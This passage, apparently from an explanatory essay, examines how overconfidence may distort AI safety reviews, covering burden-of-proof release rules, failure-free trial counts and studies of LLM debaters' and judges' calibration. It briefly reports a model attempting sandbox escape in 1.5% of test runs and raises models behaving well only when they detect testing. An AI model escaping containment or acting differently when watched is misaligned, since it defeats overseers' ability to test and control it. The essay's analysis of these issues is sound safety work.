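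The way a company organises its safety work may affect the bias. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes how OpenAI has moved safety staff closer to the people who build its models. They can then notice problems earlier, but they may find it harder to oppose a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the break-up as part of the same change. The role experiments suggest that independence matters even when everyone is honest, since the interns stayed biased when they had nothing to gain from it. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the company describing their work as "complementing our safety cases".

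The students in Engel and Glöckner's study were judging a theft, so applying the results to engineers and executives is an extrapolation. Also, safety staff choose their jobs, and some may be looking for danger from the start. If so, coherence shifts could make them too confident that a safe model is dangerous.

Researchers could test the comparison directly by planting a flaw in a fictional AI system, so that the correct answer would be known, unlike in the Quest and stolen-cash cases. Half the reviewers would help write the system's safety case before assessing it, and the other half would only assess it. All of them would be offered a bonus for finding the flaw, and at several points they would estimate the probability that the system was safe. If the argument applies to people who approve AI systems, the reviewers who helped write the safety case would become more confident than the others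 that the system was safe, and would miss the flaw more often.

Developers may also get feedback that jurors seldom receive. They can release a model in stages, monitor how it behaves and withdraw it. If a team is repeatedly wrong about common failures, it can learn that its confidence is too high. But feedback doesn't help with a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, and Robinson thinks "the time for trial and error is over".

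### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Some safety rules take effect unless the developer can rule out a danger. In a hypothetical scenario Anthropic published in 2024, a model triggers a warning level when its developers are "unable to rule out" that it could cause a catastrophe, even though it may not have that ability. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its precautions for its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model would reach the highest level of concern for cyber capabilities. The company also required staff to pause certain activities after a serious security alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

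Such rules reverse the burden of proof by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than only after somebody proves that it is. Doubt then favours caution. This gives an advantage to anyone who objects to release, much as the reasonable-doubt instruction helped those arguing for acquittal in MacCoun and Kerr's mock juries.

As with a stricter standard in court, inflated confidence can weaken the rule without cancelling it. Suppose a reviewer may waive extra safeguards only if the probability of danger is below 5%. If she leans towards release and overestimates the odds of safety by a factor of 9.3, as in the earlier example, she will waive the safeguards whenever the probability of danger, given the evidence, is below 33%. That is much too lax, but still far more cautious than requiring safeguards only when the probability of danger is at least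 95%.

Taken literally, the rule would apply to almost every model, because nobody can rule out danger completely. Reviewers must therefore decide which possibilities are serious enough to count, and their confidence affects the decision again. The required level of confidence may also be far higher than in a criminal court. If wrongly releasing a model is 1,000 times as harmful as wrongly holding it back, the formula that weighs the two errors requires a probability of safety above 99.9%.

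OpenAI now wants other companies to accept a similar burden. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. It suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A measured limit applies however confident the reviewers feel. But OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which somebody will have to judge.

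### Counting trials without a failure

A developer could avoid relying on anyone's feeling of confidence by requiring a certain number of successful trials. Suppose the goal is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999*ⁿ*. That falls below 5% when

*n* > ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2,

so 2,995 trials without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. This 95% describes the test and not a reviewer's belief. It means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass at most 5% of the time.

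Smaller tests can easily miss a problem. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its isolated test environment, or sandbox, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 100 independent runs would have a 22% chance of showing no escape attempts, while 2,995 runs would show about 45 on average. Testing soon becomes impractical for dangers that must be much rarer, because showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

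A reviewer can check whether a model has had 500 trials or 2,995, but she can still persuade herself that a particular failure shouldn't count because the test was faulty. Counting even one failure would raise the number of trials required from 2,995 to about 4,740. She must also judge whether the trials resemble real use, because a model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers track how often models detect testing and set limits that block a model from proceeding.

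More trials can't resolve that doubt. If a reviewer is 95% sure that the failure rate is low, provided that the trials are representative, but only 80% sure that they are, her overall confidence should be 76%. Even unlimited trials would raise that to no more than 80%, leaving aside the chance that the system is safe although the trials were unrepresentative. But if she leans towards approval and her 80% drifts up to 98%, her overall confidence rises to 93% without any new trials. To guard against this, the developer could decide before testing what will count as a failure and which conditions of use the trials must cover, and have someone who didn't build the system check that the trials covered them.

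## Do AI models grow overconfident as they argue or judge?

When a developer runs safety trials on an AI model, another model may decide which trials count as failures. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) says that using language models as judges is ubiquitous in AI development. These judges supply rewards during training and rank models for decisions about deployment. If a judge reports 97% confidence that a system passed, that figure could help the system meet the developer's threshold for approval, even if the evidence supports much less confidence.

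### Debaters that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate six policy motions. Each side wrote its opening speech without seeing the other's, then wrote a rebuttal and a closing speech with access to all the earlier rounds. After every speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private note.

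The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups, which gives 120 debaters per set-up. Different models faced each other in one set-up, and each model debated a copy of itself in the other three. The table shows the average bets as percentages.

| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
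| Copy, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copy, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | none |
| Copy, with both bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

All but one of these averages must be too high. Each debate has one winner, so 60 of the 120 debaters in each set-up win, whoever judges them, and well-calibrated bets would average 50% in every round. In debates between different models, the closing bets averaged 33 points above that. Unlike the confidence ratings in the Quest experiments, these bets are probabilities that can be checked against a known share of winners.

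Two debaters with different information can both reasonably expect to win, and here each had seen its own closing speech but not its opponent's. So Prasad and Nguyen aren't quite right to call it logically impossible for both sides of a single debate to be more than 75% confident of winning. Over many debates, though, such cases should balance out, and they didn't.

The rise in confidence is also an error. An argument that improves one side's chances of winning reduces the other's by the same amount, so the average bet should not change, yet it rose by 7 to 11 points in all four set-ups. The 120 observations come from only ten models and six motions, so they are not fully independent, but the same pattern in every set-up is hard to attribute to chance.

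Calibration was clearly poor, but the study can't show discrimination, that is, whether a bet of 90 marked a better case than a bet of 70. Measuring that requires reliable verdicts, and the researchers' jury of AI models sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The researchers got better results when they told models to consider why their opponent might win. The average bet then rose by only 3 points, from 67 to 70, though 70 was still 20 points too high.

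It is doubtful how much of this applies to a fact-finder. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, so their debaters are more like the students who outlined a speech for the prosecution or defence than like jurors. They also didn't ask the models to rate individual pieces of evidence. The bets may have risen because the models re-rated the arguments, or because each transcript contained more and more text in favour of the model's own side.

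### Debates that correct mistakes

Confidence can also rise for good reason. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) let two models argue about 10,112 yes-or-no questions on cause and effect, each with a known answer. Neither model had an assigned side. One answered first and stated its confidence, and the other could agree or object. If the second model objected, they argued for up to two more rounds, and either could change its answer.

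Debate raised the accuracy of both models, Qwen3 from 84.2% to 89.4% and a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, it corrected a wrong first answer whose stated confidence was above 90%. Confidence also rose sharply. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became more confident in it than it had been in its own, and a model that kept its answer lost no confidence.

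Some increase in confidence is justified when two reasoners agree. If their errors were independent, two models with initial accuracies of 84% and 78% would be right about 95% of the time when they agreed. But the second model read the first one's answer before answering, and the DeepSeek model was built on an earlier version of Qwen, so they probably share some errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, as it is when jurors all trust the same early witness.

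Vamosi and Forkert had also told the first speaker to be confident, which makes the high figures less surprising. The models were generally about as confident in their wrong initial answers as in their right ones, so a developer could not have used that confidence to find the errors. Asking a second model revealed many of them.

### The calibration of model judges

Models that only judge have a similar problem. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges such as GPT-4o mostly stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often. The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. GPT-4o's error was between 39 and 47 percentage points across three measurements.

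Newer models differ a good deal in how well their confidence indicates whether an answer is right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers in the 90–100% range, so its confidence hardly separated strong answers from weak ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. In the condition without buried evidence, it gave 97 of 123 answers at least 90% confidence, and 95% of those were right, but only 65% of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right.

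ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer, and Opus was, if anything, underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released by Google in the same generation, scored 0.367.

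Five models had Brier scores above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing among four options with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on how much a model knows. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.24. Only a score above 0.25, such as Flash-Lite's, is enough by itself to prove miscalibration.

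Poor calibration is less harmful if the ranking is good, because a developer can then raise the threshold. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures at 62% on average, and it resolved nine. A resolved conjecture had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than an unresolved one, compared with 50% for random guesses. But of the nine conjectures with estimates of 80% or more, the model resolved only three. No threshold on its estimates would have picked out conjectures that it was 90% likely to resolve.

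A developer could instead rescale a judge's confidence using cases with known answers. That works only if the same correction holds for the cases being judged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted to one task transfers to another.

Models aren't always overconfident. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions forecast football matches with no consistent bias in their probabilities. The result a model rated most likely came true in 73% of the forecasts with the highest relative confidence and 50% of those with the lowest.

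### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If they reason as a fact-finder does, longer reasoning could raise their confidence faster than their accuracy.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to say how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy on the task, while a system that searched for relevant evidence reached 89.3%. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning also made models more confident in their answers to questions they got wrong at every depth. That analysis leaves out the questions on which more reasoning led to the right answer, so it can't show whether the extra confidence was excessive overall.

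One record of a model's reasoning looks much like a coherence shift. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question after brief reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, it began uncertainly, invented details that supported one another, and grew more confident as it settled on a wrong answer.

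By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on problems with several valid solutions. GPT-5's score on *ConfidenceBench*, where lower is better, also improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but it did not improve further with high effort (0.121).

The tasks may explain the difference. By thinking longer, a model can find another solution or an arithmetic error, but it can't work out what climate experts concluded if it never learned their conclusions. A safety review contains both kinds of question. Longer reasoning might help a judge assess whether an argument is valid but make it too confident about how a system will behave in use.

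### Drift towards an early leaning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for coherence shifts. It relied on the principle that a rational person can't predict which way she will change her mind. If a juror is 70% sure of guilt but expects to be 80% sure after more thought, she should be 80% sure already.

The researchers had six models reason step by step, and GPT-4o scored how strongly the text favoured a conclusion, from 0 to 1. They then fitted the equation

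Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b*,

where *b* is the earlier score and Δ*b* is the change by the later one. For a rational reasoner β₁ is zero. If it is positive, beliefs that start higher tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start lower.

In one task, the model acted as a conference chair deciding whether to accept a paper, based on the abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies. This is much like a fact-finder's job, since the evidence conflicts and the chair has no assigned side. The other tasks were forecasting and disputed questions of value. β₁ was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups without debate, and averaged 0.086 per step for the conference decisions. At that rate, a model that starts 20 points more favourable to a paper than average would be about 22 points above average after one step and 30 points after five.

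GPT-4o's scores might exaggerate this drift. A model that already leans towards acceptance may begin with neutral phrases and state its view only later, which would look like a growing belief. Random scoring errors would have the opposite effect, because an early score that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. Set-ups with larger departures from zero produced worse forecasts, which gives some reason to think the drift is a real fault. He and colleagues found no similar link for the conference decisions. An instruction to think critically barely changed the average β₁ across all tasks, from 0.075 to 0.072.

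Even if the drift is real, it may not come from models re-rating the evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion and still endorsed it. A juror undergoing a coherence shift would instead come to see the fact as weak. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B, on one of the two types of reasoning.

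Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated the effect of an earlier answer from that of new evidence. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it contained no new information about the city. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, so the rise wasn't just a change in the model's wording.

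However, when the researchers added advice that contradicted the first answer, the model gave that advice too much weight. When the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell 2.6 times as far as the stated accuracy of the advice justified. When the answer was visible, confidence fell twice as far as justified, after allowing for the boost from seeing it. People in a coherence shift, by contrast, discount opposing evidence. A model judge might become too sure of its first verdict when nobody challenges it and give it up too readily when someone does. Hiding the first verdict before asking for a second would address only the overconfidence.

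One study of simulated juries offers little evidence about coherence shifts. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. For most models, the severity of the verdict was the same in 70% to 80% of comparisons. Wu compares this to jurors making up their minds early. But the models appear to have judged the two versions separately, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. The verdicts may have stayed the same just because the statement was weak evidence. Wu reported neither confidence nor ratings of the evidence.

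### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments had models rate the same items of evidence before and after they began to lean towards a verdict. The debate and *Martingale Score* experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason at length. It is therefore unknown whether current models show coherence shifts and whether such shifts raise their confidence.

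Models would be convenient subjects, because researchers can start the same model from scratch as often as they like. Some copies could rate each item in a safety case separately, others after reading the whole case, and others after giving a verdict. The case would need to be new, because a model may have read about the Quest experiments during training. It would also need a planted flaw, so that the researchers knew the right answer.

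Such a test could also show whether judges who start out alike can come to disagree about the same evidence, which human experiments have left open. When two jurors disagree about Hans, one of them may always have been more willing to convict. Fresh copies of one model don't differ in this way. If some copies approved a system and others rejected it after reading the same file, and their ratings of the evidence had diverged in line with their decisions, the disagreement would have come from chance or from the order of the evidence.
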